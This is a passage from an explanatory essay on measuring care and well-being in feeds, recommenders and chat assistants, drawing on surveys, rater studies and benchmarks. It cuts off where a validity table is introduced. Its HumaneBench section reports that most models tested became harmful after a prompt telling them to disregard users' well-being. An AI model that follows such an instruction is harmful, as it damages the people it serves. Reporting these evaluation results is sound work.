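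Much of what people report also originates offline. In 2023, Nextdoor, an app for neighbourhoods, had the highest share of users who said something there had affected them badly. Motyl read their written comments and found that the main reason was news of crimes near where they lived or worked (*How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, 2024). A follow-up study by researchers at Yale's Justice Collaboratory found that people still valued these discussions because they helped them think about how to stay safe. A post about a burglary could therefore lower Nextdoor's score on one question and raise it on another. If Nextdoor's algorithm hid the post, the first score would improve and the second might fall, but the number of burglaries would not change.

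World events also affect the answers. In spring 2023 many respondents wrote about a school shooting in Nashville, and a year later many wrote about Gaza. The sixth wave covered the 2024 presidential election, which might explain why the share of X users who said they had learned something useful rose by 9.1 points.

How often people use a service also affects its score. Suppose someone has a 1.4% chance of seeing something they'd call bad for the world on each day they open an app. If they open it on all 28 days, they have about a 33% chance of seeing at least one such thing (1 − 0.986²⁸). If they open it once a week, the chance is about 5%. Two apps with equally good feeds could therefore score 33% and 5% because people use one every day and the other once a week. The yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish between someone who saw one nasty post and someone who saw a hundred.

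A score can also change because people leave the service. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American adult users over the two years. In an invented example, 31 of 100 users report content that is bad for the world, and then 26 users leave, including 15 of those 31. If nothing else changed, the score among the remaining 74 would fall to 22%. If the next survey gives 33% instead, the feed has become considerably worse for those who stayed, but the published score has risen by only two points. The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers could check for this by looking at the earlier answers of those who left.

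People may also say yes for opposite reasons. When respondents described what had annoyed or angered them, some mentioned "the woke left" and others intolerance of transgender people and racial minorities. A company that removed everything either group complained about would probably please neither, and users might feel censored. Motyl raises this possibility, since some platforms have been showing less political content. He suspects that these reductions explain part of the fall in negative experiences between 2023 and 2024, which is plausible, but many other things changed in the same year. Researchers can learn more about an algorithm by putting the Neely questions to people whose feeds they have changed at random.

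### A comparison of six algorithms

A fair comparison of algorithms keeps everything else the same. *What Are We Optimizing For?* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2024) came close to doing this on MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and get recommendations for other films. A research group at the University of Minnesota runs the site.

The team used two older algorithms and four newer ones. The older two use collaborative filtering, which recommends films based on many people's ratings. One finds users whose ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. The other, SVD, describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists fit together. The newer four use deep learning, which relies on large neural networks. One of them, NCF, uses a neural network to calculate how well a user and a film fit, while BERT4Rec and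 SSE-PT also use the order in which someone rated films. The researchers chose these four because they ranked high on a leaderboard for accurately predicting ratings in an old set of MovieLens data.

They trained all six on 983,376 recent ratings and emailed a survey to 3,537 active members, 445 of whom replied. Each person saw four pages, each with a list of 12 films. Three lists came from deep-learning algorithms and one from an older algorithm, and chance decided which ones a person got. After each list, people answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the averages:

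| Algorithm | Satisfaction | Accuracy | Trust | Transparency | Diversity | Novelty | Unexpectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (older) | 3.50 | 3.28 | 3.50 | 3.59 | 3.96 | 2.76 | 2.61 |
| NCF (deep) | 3.46 | 3.21 | 3.47 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| Similar users (older) | 3.16 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.57 |
| GLocal-K (deep) | 3.14 | 2.88 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 2.36 |
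| SSE-PT (deep) | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 3.97 | 2.54 | 3.25 |
| BERT4Rec (deep) | 3.12 | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.93 | 3.66 | 2.97 | 2.67 |

The satisfaction column doesn't quite support Sun and colleagues' summary of this as a weakness of deep learning compared with the older methods. SVD and NCF have the highest ratings, with no significant difference between them, and the other older algorithm is level with the remaining three. The table does show that a high place on an accuracy leaderboard is a poor guide to how satisfied people are. The gap in satisfaction between the best and worst algorithms is 0.38 points, and individual answers typically varied by about a point either side of the average, so many people would have preferred a list from a "worse" algorithm.

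The researchers used the inventors' published settings for the deep-learning algorithms and didn't tune them for the new data. They acknowledge that careful tuning can change such comparisons, so the results apply to these versions of the algorithms. None of the seven questions concerned care, sharing or collaboration, but the same study design would work for questions that did. For example, a neighbourhood app could show people lists of posts from several algorithms and ask which list would make them more likely to help someone.

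### What the path analysis adds

Sun and colleagues also wanted to know why people preferred some lists. They used path analysis, a set of linked regressions. Researchers draw arrows from causes to effects, and the software estimates how strongly each variable is associated with the next when the others stay the same.

In the resulting diagram, an algorithm affects how diverse, novel and unexpected a list seems. Diversity and novelty make the list seem more transparent, and unexpectedness makes it seem less so. Transparency and diversity raise perceived accuracy. Accuracy, transparency and diversity all raise trust, while unexpectedness lowers it. Accuracy, trust and transparency lead to satisfaction and together account for 55% of its variation.

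Users found SSE-PT's lists nearly as diverse as those of the older algorithms, but also the most unexpected. They gave it the lowest ratings for transparency and trust, and one of the lowest for satisfaction.

The arrows deserve less confidence than the table of averages. People were randomly assigned to lists, so the lists probably caused the differences between the averages. Trust was not randomly assigned, and each person answered all seven questions on the same page. Someone who liked a list may have rated it highly for accuracy and trust for that reason, in which case the arrow from trust to satisfaction would point the wrong way. The team also started with many arrows and removed the weak ones, which tends to make a diagram fit the study's participants better than it would fit other people. Sun and colleagues also list as a limitation that they measured each quality with only one question.

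Some users' answers didn't fit the diagram at all. Of the 294 who wrote down what they wanted from a recommender, 52 mentioned only accuracy, while 54 wanted both accuracy and films they hadn't heard of. Another 27 asked for more transparency. But one user trusted MovieLens because they couldn't tell where a recommendation came from, and found traceable ones mechanical. Another wanted a recommender "that would challenge my tastes without offending me", which seems hard to do with a list of 12 titles.

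### Can people tell what they will like?

The people in this study judged lists of films without watching the films. Their ratings are useful only if people have some idea of what they will enjoy, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to future events. In one well-known experiment, people predicted their own enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's report of it than from a description of it.

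Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this on the same website. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens showed members a film's title and asked if they had seen it. Those who hadn't could guess how they would rate it, from half a star to five stars. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day after guessing.

To explain what a guess might contribute, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts:

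rating = the film's general appeal + how generous this person's ratings are + how well the film suits this person + chance

No forecast can account for chance, which includes the evening on which a person watched a film and the company they had. An algorithm with millions of ratings can estimate very well a film's general appeal and how generously a person rates. It can also estimate how well a film suits a person, but only from tastes that their ratings already show. The person, however, may know that the trailer didn't interest them, or that a friend with good taste was enthusiastic about the film.

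| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All machine forecasts combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Algorithm using similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Algorithm related to SVD | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

People did better than every algorithm in correlation and average error. The last column shows how well people and algorithms predicted which of two films the same person would rate higher. Only 77 members had rated enough films for this test. People almost certainly did better on it than MovieLens's own prediction, which was barely better than guessing, but their lead over the algorithms that Chen and colleagues trained could be due to chance.

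Adding a member's guess about a film to all the algorithms' forecasts cut the squared error by 26%. The member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace it, so a platform can't ask a few questions once and then rely on the answers. The algorithms did at least as well as people on old films with thousands of ratings.

Ratings given at least a month after the guess matched it as closely as ratings given soon after. This suggests that people weren't just sticking to a number they had already given, since that should make the match closest soon after the guess. Members also made 238 guesses about films that they had already rated, often years earlier, and had apparently forgotten. These guesses can't have influenced the old ratings, but the two had a correlation of 0.67.

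Ratings of unseen films are therefore useful, at least from film enthusiasts. It is much less clear whether ratings of care that people have not yet received would be useful too. Most people have watched hundreds of films and know what enjoying one is like, but Ruth may have had little practice at predicting which neighbour's help she would be glad of.

### Who answers, and about what

Any survey of a sample contains chance error, which a larger sample reduces. On the Neely learning question, Nextdoor's score rose by 7.9 points with a margin of error of 8.1, so the rise may be due to chance. Four times as many Nextdoor users would halve the margin to about 4, and a 7.9-point rise would then exceed it. Nextdoor's margin is about twice Instagram's, presumably because fewer panel members use Nextdoor.

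A larger sample doesn't help if the wrong people answer. MovieLens showed its question 3,004,084 times and got no answer 98.8% of the time. That figure overstates how many members ignored the question, because the 22,382 members involved saw it 134 times each on average. About 14% of them made at least one guess. Sun and colleagues also got a 14% response rate by email.

Non-response can inflate ratings. Suppose the 14% who answer are keen users and give an algorithm an average of 3.5 out of 5, while the other 86% would have given it 3.0. The true average is 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 3.0 = 3.07, so the survey overstates it by 0.43, which is more than the gap between Sun and colleagues' best and worst algorithms. Emailing ten times as many people of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 3.5. The ranking of the algorithms might stay the same, because less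 keen users could rate every list lower by the same amount. It would change if the missing users had different tastes, for instance if they cared less about obscure films than those who replied.

The Neely index does much better here, but it also misses people. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, which used the same panel, reports that 41.3% of those who received the recruitment survey responded when the panel began. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context* says recruits now get $5 with the survey and $15 more for returning it. Once people have joined, 70% to 80% typically answer any one survey, according to the USC Center for Economic and Social Research's *Understanding America Study* (2023). Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 29% to 33% of the people first approached answer a given survey. The panel's researchers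 give more weight to groups with too few respondents, which corrects for differences in things like age and education. It doesn't correct for a dislike of screens, which may well go with different experiences online.

People also choose what to rate. MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. At these rates, with 1,000 films of each kind, members would rate 102 of the first and 6 of the second. If every film turned out as expected, the recorded ratings would average 4.8 stars, but the average would be 3 if members watched and rated everything. Ten times as many films would produce 1,080 ratings with the same 4.8 average.

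Strong feelings probably also influence whether people rate a film. Members later rated the film after 3.4% of the guesses they were surest about and 0.6% of those they were least sure about, and they were surest about films they expected to love or hate. Voluntary ratings are therefore likely to contain too many extreme opinions, though in this case mostly favourable ones.

The same thing would happen in Ruth's neighbourhood group. Members who asked for help and got none may stop posting, and a survey that appears after each completed favour will never reach them. Statisticians can compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of answers that rarely appear. Chen and colleagues did this, and the members' guesses still did better than the algorithms. The correction assumes that the answers are missing for reasons the researchers can observe. For Ruth's group, surveying everybody who asked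 for help would be simpler.

### Copying other people's ratings

Ratings on many sites are public, and people may follow those who rated before them, which is called herding. Herding is hard to detect from the ratings alone, because each person who up-voted a popular post might have liked it independently. An experimenter can test for herding by casting some first votes at random and comparing how later voters rate the posts.

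Herding makes a large number of ratings look more informative than it is. Suppose exactly half the members of a group would like a certain post. One voter in five judges it honestly, and the other four copy a vote picked at random from those already cast. After 1,000 votes, the post will have an average of 63% up-votes if the first vote was up and 37% if it was down. After a million votes, the averages are 53% and 47%, so the first vote still makes a difference of about seven points. More votes would eventually remove this bias, but far too slowly to be useful. If everyone after the first voter copied, more votes wouldn't reduce it at all. And if the site shows popular posts to more people, a post whose first vote is up will also collect its votes sooner.

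Recommenders can influence ratings in a similar way. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Cosley and colleagues and by Adomavicius and colleagues, which found that showing people a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. An algorithm that displays its predictions can therefore appear more accurate than it is.

MovieLens displays predictions throughout its site, so Chen and colleagues checked whether members had copied them. Members' guesses matched the prediction to the nearest half-star 14.9% of the time. Random pairings of each member's guesses with predictions for other films matched 13.1% of the time, so there was little sign of copying. The Neely respondents answer privately, so they can't copy each other. What they have read about a platform may still influence their answers, and that would be difficult to measure.

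### Remembering the past four weeks

The Neely questions rely on memory, and people forget more than one might expect. In 1,444 cases, MovieLens members said they had seen a film they had already rated, and rated it again. For the 238 apparently forgotten films mentioned earlier, members said they had not seen a film they had rated. Some of these may have been slips, or films people had rated without watching, but a post that takes a few seconds to read is probably easier to forget than a two-hour film. Even when people remembered a film, they gave it the same rating only 49% of the time, after a typical gap of three years.

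Respondents often mention shootings and wars. Motyl takes this as evidence that the survey works, since people's reports follow real events. It could also be another sign that people remember dramatic posts and forget merely unpleasant ones. If so, the index gives too little weight to small, frequent annoyances, and probably to small kindnesses too.

The alternative is to ask in the moment, as Facebook did when it asked people whether a post was worth their time. This mostly avoids the problem of forgetting. However, each question interrupts someone, covers only one post, and may reach people while they are in the impulsive mood that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Someone on their fortieth short video might say it was worth their time, then regret the evening the next day. It may be best to ask the same people both in the moment and later, and look at where their answers differ.

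A larger sample doesn't correct for forgetting, because the added respondents forget too. A comparison between two services can still be fair if people forget the same amount about each. That's plausible for Facebook and Instagram, but less so for a feed of strangers' posts and a call with one's daughter.

Taking part repeatedly could also change people's answers. Respondents who say yes get follow-up questions, so they might learn to say no to finish sooner. Motyl considers this highly unlikely because reported negative experiences declined on some services but not on others, and because people who reported one in an earlier wave were more likely to report one again (a correlation of about 0.35). The first argument is stronger, since the correlation would exist even if everybody had become somewhat more reluctant to say yes. Comparing new panel members with experienced ones would give a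 clearer answer.

### Controls that only seem to work

A person can also be satisfied for reasons unrelated to what the algorithm does. If an app adds a slider marked "more posts from neighbours" but doesn't connect it to anything, some users will move it, notice a post from a neighbour, and conclude that the slider works.

Psychologists call this an illusion of control, a term Langer introduced in 1975. As *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024) explains, people can overestimate their influence even when an outcome is purely random, and researchers often induce the illusion deliberately in experiments. The illusion is a particular problem for statements such as "I feel in control of my news feed", the indicator Stray and colleagues suggest. A dummy slider could raise agreement with that statement without giving users any control.

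The illusion is probably weaker when people can see what a control has done. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a system that lets users of the social network Bluesky design their own feeds. Ten people compared three versions, each with more controls than the last. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people's experiences depended more on whether they could check what had happened and correct it. The study is very small, but the result makes sense. An ordinary feed changes every time users open it, so they can't easily tell what a slider has done. If the app shows that the slider moved six posts up the feed, they can check.

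An experiment with three groups would reveal a dummy slider, but surveying more users would not, because a slider that does nothing could still please all of them. Suppose people with no slider rate their satisfaction at 3.0, people with a dummy slider at 3.4, and people with a working one at 3.5. A company that compared only the first and last groups would credit its algorithm with the whole half-point improvement, although the dummy slider alone produced 0.4 points.

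## Can raters and models stand in for users?

YouTube's recommender chooses from billions of videos. YouTube sends viewers millions of surveys a month, according to a product manager quoted by vidIQ, a company that sells tools to video makers. If viewers returned five million answers a month, each about a different video, it would take almost 17 years to get just one person's opinion of each of a billion videos. A recommender also has to estimate how much a particular viewer would value a particular video at a particular time, and almost none of those combinations have a survey answer.

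When platforms lack answers from users, they predict what those users would have answered, pay other people to judge items, or train software to imitate those raters.

### Predicting survey answers

YouTube realised in 2011 that clicks were a poor guide, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a post on the company's blog by Cristos Goodrow, who works on recommendations there. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, might click on one video after another of fans talking about the match. YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also regret some of what they watch, so YouTube began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars.

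YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Someone who spends 20 minutes on a five-star video, 10 on a three-star one and 30 on a two-star one has an hour of watch time but only 20 minutes of valued watch time.

Hardly anyone rates every video, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings viewers did give to predict the missing ones. The model presumably learns how those ratings relate to what the system recorded, such as how long the person watched and whether they pressed "like". It can then estimate a rating for any viewer and any video.

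Goodrow doesn't explain exactly how the estimate affects the ranking. He says there is no set formula, and that the system gives little weight to shares from a person who shares everything, including videos they rate badly. One simple method would be to multiply the expected viewing time by the chance of a four- or five-star rating. A video with an expected viewing time of 30 minutes and a 30% chance would score 9, and one with 12 minutes and a 90% chance would score 10.8. The second video would therefore rank first, whereas ranking by viewing time alone would put it second.

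YouTube checks the model by keeping some survey answers out of the training data and comparing them with the model's predictions. This is a sensible test, although Goodrow gives no results. However, all the held-back answers come from people who answer surveys. If everyone else has different tastes, the model could pass the test and still be wrong about most of the audience.

Predictions can also stop matching users' real answers. Suppose 80% of people who finish a cookery video would give it four or five stars, and the model learns this. The app then introduces autoplay, and more videos play to the end after people have left the room. Only 60% of the people counted as finishing would now rate the video that highly, but the model keeps predicting 80% until it gets new answers. In the meantime, the company's charts show valued watch time going up. Ranking by the predictions makes the problem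 worse, because the videos at the top will tend to be ones the model overrates.

A platform therefore has to keep surveying people after it has a model. YouTube apparently does. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted the company's Beaupré as saying that survey responses still feed into recommendations. Survey wording matters too. When the satisfaction model was new, Arab News reported that it looked for videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, a more demanding standard than four stars. The Mozilla Foundation doubts that YouTube puts satisfaction ahead of engagement, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the weights.

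A neighbourhood app could train a similar model on answers to the question "Did you get the help you asked for?" But the model could use only what the app records. If two requests for supper each received 12 replies and 30 hearts, but only one led to supper, the model would predict the same answer for both.

### Paying people to judge

Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. For news and information, the company has human evaluators judge things like the speaker's reputation and whether the video delivers what it promises. A model then extends their judgements to every video.

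In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Edwin Chen proposed having raters judge whether a feed brings people closer to their friends and family. Chen had worked at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and he founded Surge AI, which sells human ratings. He therefore had a commercial interest in platforms taking his advice.

The full proposal, on Surge AI's blog, starts with search engines. If someone asks when Barack Obama was born, a good results page displays the answer, so nobody needs to click. Google and Bing therefore have trained raters judge how relevant each result is to the query. Chen wants social platforms to write down their own principle and have raters score posts against it.

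For closeness, raters would score each post from 1 to 5 on how close it made them feel to their friends and relatives. A 5 means the rater wants to phone the person who posted it, a 3 means they would ignore the post, a 2 means they might not answer that person's next call, and a 1 means they would decline an invitation to Thanksgiving. To choose between two algorithms, a platform would show 1,000 raters the top five posts from each and launch the one that scored higher.

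Chen often prefers trained raters to users. Users are busy, engineers have to review and release each new survey question, and no user will read 50 pages of guidelines on whether a pet counts as family. Also, only certain types of people answer surveys. He recalls working on recommenders that engineers had deliberately made worse, and satisfaction in the user surveys then went up.

He compares the choice between surveying users and paying raters to the trade-off between bias and variance. An estimate's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, which is the square of its standard error. Suppose a user survey is unbiased but gets so few answers that its standard error is 0.3 points, while paid raters score 0.2 points too high on average, with a standard error of 0.1. The expected squared error is then 0.09 for the survey and 0.05 for the raters, so the raters give the more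 accurate estimate on average.

users: 0² + 0.3² = 0.09

paid raters: 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05

With this few answers, the raters do better. With nine times as many from both groups, the standard errors fall to a third, and the totals become 0.01 for users and about 0.04 for raters. On these numbers, paid raters are the better choice only when answers are scarce. But the calculation assumes that user surveys are unbiased, and Chen's story about the degraded recommenders suggests that some are not.

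As a trial, 100 Surge raters evaluated their own Facebook feeds. On a scale from −2 (horrible) to +2 (amazing), Facebook scored 0.47, roughly midway between "neutral" and "pretty good". The trial included no second feed for comparison.

Since the raters judged their own feeds, the trial was a paid survey of users. One rater, who had had a stroke and used a wheelchair, gave the lowest mark to a friend's dark joke. A doctor had once warned this rater that they might remain "a vegetable". Another gave the top mark to a photograph of a friend with breast cancer, because it reminded them how strong she was. A stranger could not have guessed either rating from the post, however long the guidelines were. Paying users is a good way to raise the response rate, but the trial doesn't show that raters can answer for other people.

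The analogy with search is weakest here. Anyone can check whether a web page gives the right date of birth. A stranger could probably judge whether a reply to Ruth contains sound advice about cooking while sitting down, but not whether she was glad to get the reply.

### How Jigsaw's raters labelled compassion

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offers software that automatically scores comments for compassion. Websites send text to its Perspective API, which returns scores between 0 and 1. The API launched in 2017 to detect toxicity, which roughly means rudeness that makes people leave a discussion. In April 2024, Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes", such as nuance, curiosity, reasoning and personal stories (Hi-Network, 2024). Bridging means favouring content that opposing groups both value, or that has qualities thought to ease division.

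*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Jigsaw staff, describes how people labelled such qualities. The team started with more than 20 concepts. In a first pilot, 40 crowd workers judged about 200 posts, with an average of five judgements per post, and agreed very little. Agreement improved somewhat in a second pilot with clearer definitions. The team settled on six qualities: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, moral outrage and alienation (language that treats a person or group as inferior or as not belonging). A comment counted as compassionate if it identified with other people's feelings or showed concern or support for them.

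The team then hired raters through a staffing agency, at first for $15 an hour, and trained them in small groups. The raters discussed examples, and the team used their feedback to revise the definitions. Over ten weeks, the raters labelled 11,973 comments from news sites, at a minimum of 30 an hour, and met weekly to discuss difficult cases. Compassion and the other qualities are rare in news comments, so the team first used an existing model to pick out comments likely to have them. This made the raters less likely to see kinds of compassion that the model didn't recognise.

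The resulting dataset is a public benchmark, and the team also trained classifiers on it. These classifiers learn which wordings go with each label and then score new text. Jigsaw's live models may not have been trained on these comments.

To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The table compares the new raters with crowd workers who had earlier labelled a similar amount of data using a template, without discussion. It treats the dataset's "empathy" and "constructive" labels as compassion and reasoning.

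| Quality | Earlier crowd workers | Raters who met weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | no data | 0.489 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |

Discussion seems to have helped a lot, but an alpha of 0.442 is still modest. If raters find compassion in 20% of comments, then when one rater sees it in a comment, there is only about a 55% chance that another will too (0.2 + 0.442 × 0.8). For curiosity the figure would be 70%. Raters can point to a follow-up question in the text. Compassion is vaguer, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues note that people may take it to mean seeing another person's point of view or sharing their feelings.

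Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right. Raters who meet every week may get better at recognising compassion, or they may just settle on shared conventions. Comparing groups that trained separately would help show which happened. The project had two groups, but the paper gives only one agreement figure for each quality.

### A score that is about to disappear

The Perspective API is still in service as of October 2026, but only until 31 December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company will not help users move to another tool. Once the API closes, nobody will be able to reproduce a study or ranking that used its live scores.

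*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or examined the service. Its criticisms concern toxicity rather than the bridging attributes, but several would matter for any such score. For example, Jigsaw retrained its model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A care score that changed like this would make an unchanged product look better or worse.

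The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw set its toxicity scale using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a comment is very toxic, or that 80% of people would call it toxic. Suppose the compassion score worked the same way, and that 0.8 meant odds of four to one in a collection where half the comments were compassionate. If only 5% of comments on a real site are compassionate, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19. A score of 0.8 multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 19, which is about a 17% chance that the comment is compassionate.

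### Whose judgement, and what averaging hides

The bridging dataset comes with unusually complete demographic details about its seven raters. All lived alone in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Six described themselves as liberal and the seventh preferred not to say. One said it was very hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics, and another knew little about Canadian politics or Catholic teaching, both of which came up in the comments. No rater identified as conservative, even though the labels are for a score meant to help people talk across political divides. They may still have been excellent raters.

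Schmer-Galunder and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw documented neither the demographics of its annotators nor how they worked, so outsiders could measure the biases of its toxicity classifier but not trace their causes. For example, the classifier gave African-American English disproportionately high toxicity scores, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

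Hiring a more varied group of raters wouldn't solve everything, because most projects then combine the ratings into one label. Two sets of labels can have the same majority verdict but very different levels of agreement, as DIGIT notes in its report on a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. For example, five readers might rate the compassion of the reply "You're so brave, everything happens for a reason!" to Ruth as 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The average is 3, the same as if all five had rated it 3. If Ruth can't bear being told that everything happens for a reason, the average doesn't reflect how compassionate she would find the reply.

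The same study used simulations to work out how many raters a benchmark needs. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes simulations with total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and one to 500 raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the usual three to five raters per item were too few for reliable results and that at least ten are necessary. For example, if 60% of people would call a reply compassionate, a panel of three will reach the opposite verdict 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32%. A project that needs only majority verdicts should still spread its budget over many items, but measuring how opinions differ requires more raters on each.

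Averages also look more trustworthy than the judgements behind them. Statisticians estimate the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of a single rater:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.44, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.80, and the average of 20 about 0.94, although individual raters still disagree as much as before. A platform can reasonably use the average to compare two algorithms over thousands of posts. To decide what to show Ruth, it would do better to predict how she, or at least people in her position, would judge the reply.

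### HumaneBench and other tests for chat assistants

A chat assistant writes new text for each user, so nobody can label its replies in advance. Benchmark developers instead write a set of scenarios, collect each model's replies and score them.

HumaneBench tests how well language models respect and protect people's well-being. Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, wrote 800 scenarios based on eight principles, as Built In reports. Scores run from −1 to +1. The benchmark tests models under three conditions, including normal use and a prompt telling the model to disregard people's interests.

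ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably in normal use, but ten became harmful after that one prompt. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably. That makes 14 models, the number given on the test makers' own event page, Building Humane Tech's *Can AI Be Humane?*. The four models that passed have since had successors, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The effect of the prompt matters more, because companies that build products on these models write their own instructions. A good score in normal use may therefore not carry over to the product.

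Models that do well on such a test aren't necessarily the ones people prefer to talk to. Prolific, a research firm that sells access to panels of raters, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE that ranks models by this preference. GPT-5, one of HumaneBench's four successes, was 42nd on it, while GPT-5.2 Chat, a version tuned for conversation, was 11th. The two results are compatible, because an assistant that declines to prolong a late-night conversation may protect the user's well-being but be less popular for it. Preferences also differed among HUMAINE's more than 20,000 participants, more by age than by any other demographic factor.

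*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is newer and much larger. It has 809 measures of whether a model supports or undermines a person's psychological, physical and social well-being. It tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, six per measure for each model. The models did what experts considered desirable in 68.7% of evaluations, but avoided the harms the experts had identified in only 53.1%. The conversations involved no real users whose well-being could be affected, and another language model scored them, with audits and expert reviews as a check.

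### How well do language models agree with people?

In the simplest version of this method, researchers describe the quality they want to measure in a prompt, and a language model returns a score. They can also include examples that people have rated. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated 36 items on nine scales, including empathic language, and wrote a short reason for each rating. To score a new item, the software looked up examples from this collection and added all five ratings and reasons to the model's prompt. The prompt at least included the raters' disagreements, although the researchers then checked the model's scores against the average of the five ratings.

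Confidence in model judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported over 80% agreement with people, about the same as between human experts. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 80% would be roughly 0.6 on alpha's scale. That study looked at the general quality of chatbot answers, and most later studies have also looked at qualities like helpfulness and accuracy. *UDHRBench* (2026) describes judgement against explicit moral standards as largely unexplored, and lists known faults of model judges, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position.

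*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) provides the best evidence on something close to care. It compared language models with experts and crowd workers. The models were generally reliable where the experts agreed, and much more reliable than the crowd workers. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. A language model might therefore be good at judging whether a reply includes a question for Ruth. Experts are more likely to disagree about whether the reply shows real understanding of her, and when they do, there is no settled answer to check the model against.

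*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that two judge models gave different absolute scores in emotionally sensitive conversations but ranked the assistants in much the same order. This supports claims that one assistant did better than another, provided the same judge scored both, but not a fixed pass mark, such as a rule that a product must score at least 0.7 for compassion. Comparisons over time may not be possible, because companies can retrain or retire a closed model at any time, as Bavaresco (2025) warns. Anyone who replaces the Perspective API with a closed model takes on the same risk again.

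A judge can have high overall agreement with human raters and still miss the failures that matter most. If five replies in 100 are harmful, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* found that LLM judges do tend to approve nearly everything, and that taking a majority vote among several judges helped only slightly. Treating a reply as suspect when even a few judges objected worked much better. For a care score, it would make sense to report separately how often the judge flagged replies that people found hurtful.

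### Does compassionate text help anyone?

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues asked their raters to take the perspective of a comment's author and consider what that person felt and intended. This is fair to authors whom a rater dislikes, but it means that the labels describe care only from the author's side. One of their example comments tells somebody "that it really will work out okay!" The author clearly means well, but the label doesn't show whether the reader felt better or whether things did work out.

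The software has even less context than the raters' instructions allow for. The Perspective API scores a short text without information about who wrote it or what it replies to. It gives "So sorry, thinking of you" the same score whether the message is a reply to Ruth's post about her operation or comes from someone who promised to cook for her and forgot. The message about supper at 12 Mill Lane would probably score low.

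An A/B test could show whether the scores help people like Ruth. The new version would put the replies with the highest compassion scores first. A week later, the platform would ask everyone who had requested help whether they had got what they needed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest evidence so far. Its six-month field test found no effect on users' well-being when it pooled the results for five ranking algorithms, two of them built on Jigsaw's attributes.

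## Does the score measure what its name says?

A score named "care" might mostly measure politeness. To validate it, researchers predict what results they would see if it did measure care, then check whether those results appear. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case where such checks exposed a bad proxy. American healthcare organisations used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Patients who have trouble seeing a doctor cost little, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy, and that only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black.

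### Tests that a care score could fail

Suppose the makers of Ruth's neighbourhood app ask members, "In the past month, did people here look after you when you needed it?" Members answer from 1 to 5, and the average is the app's care score. The table gives five kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach's longer list, each with an invented result that would cast doubt on this score.

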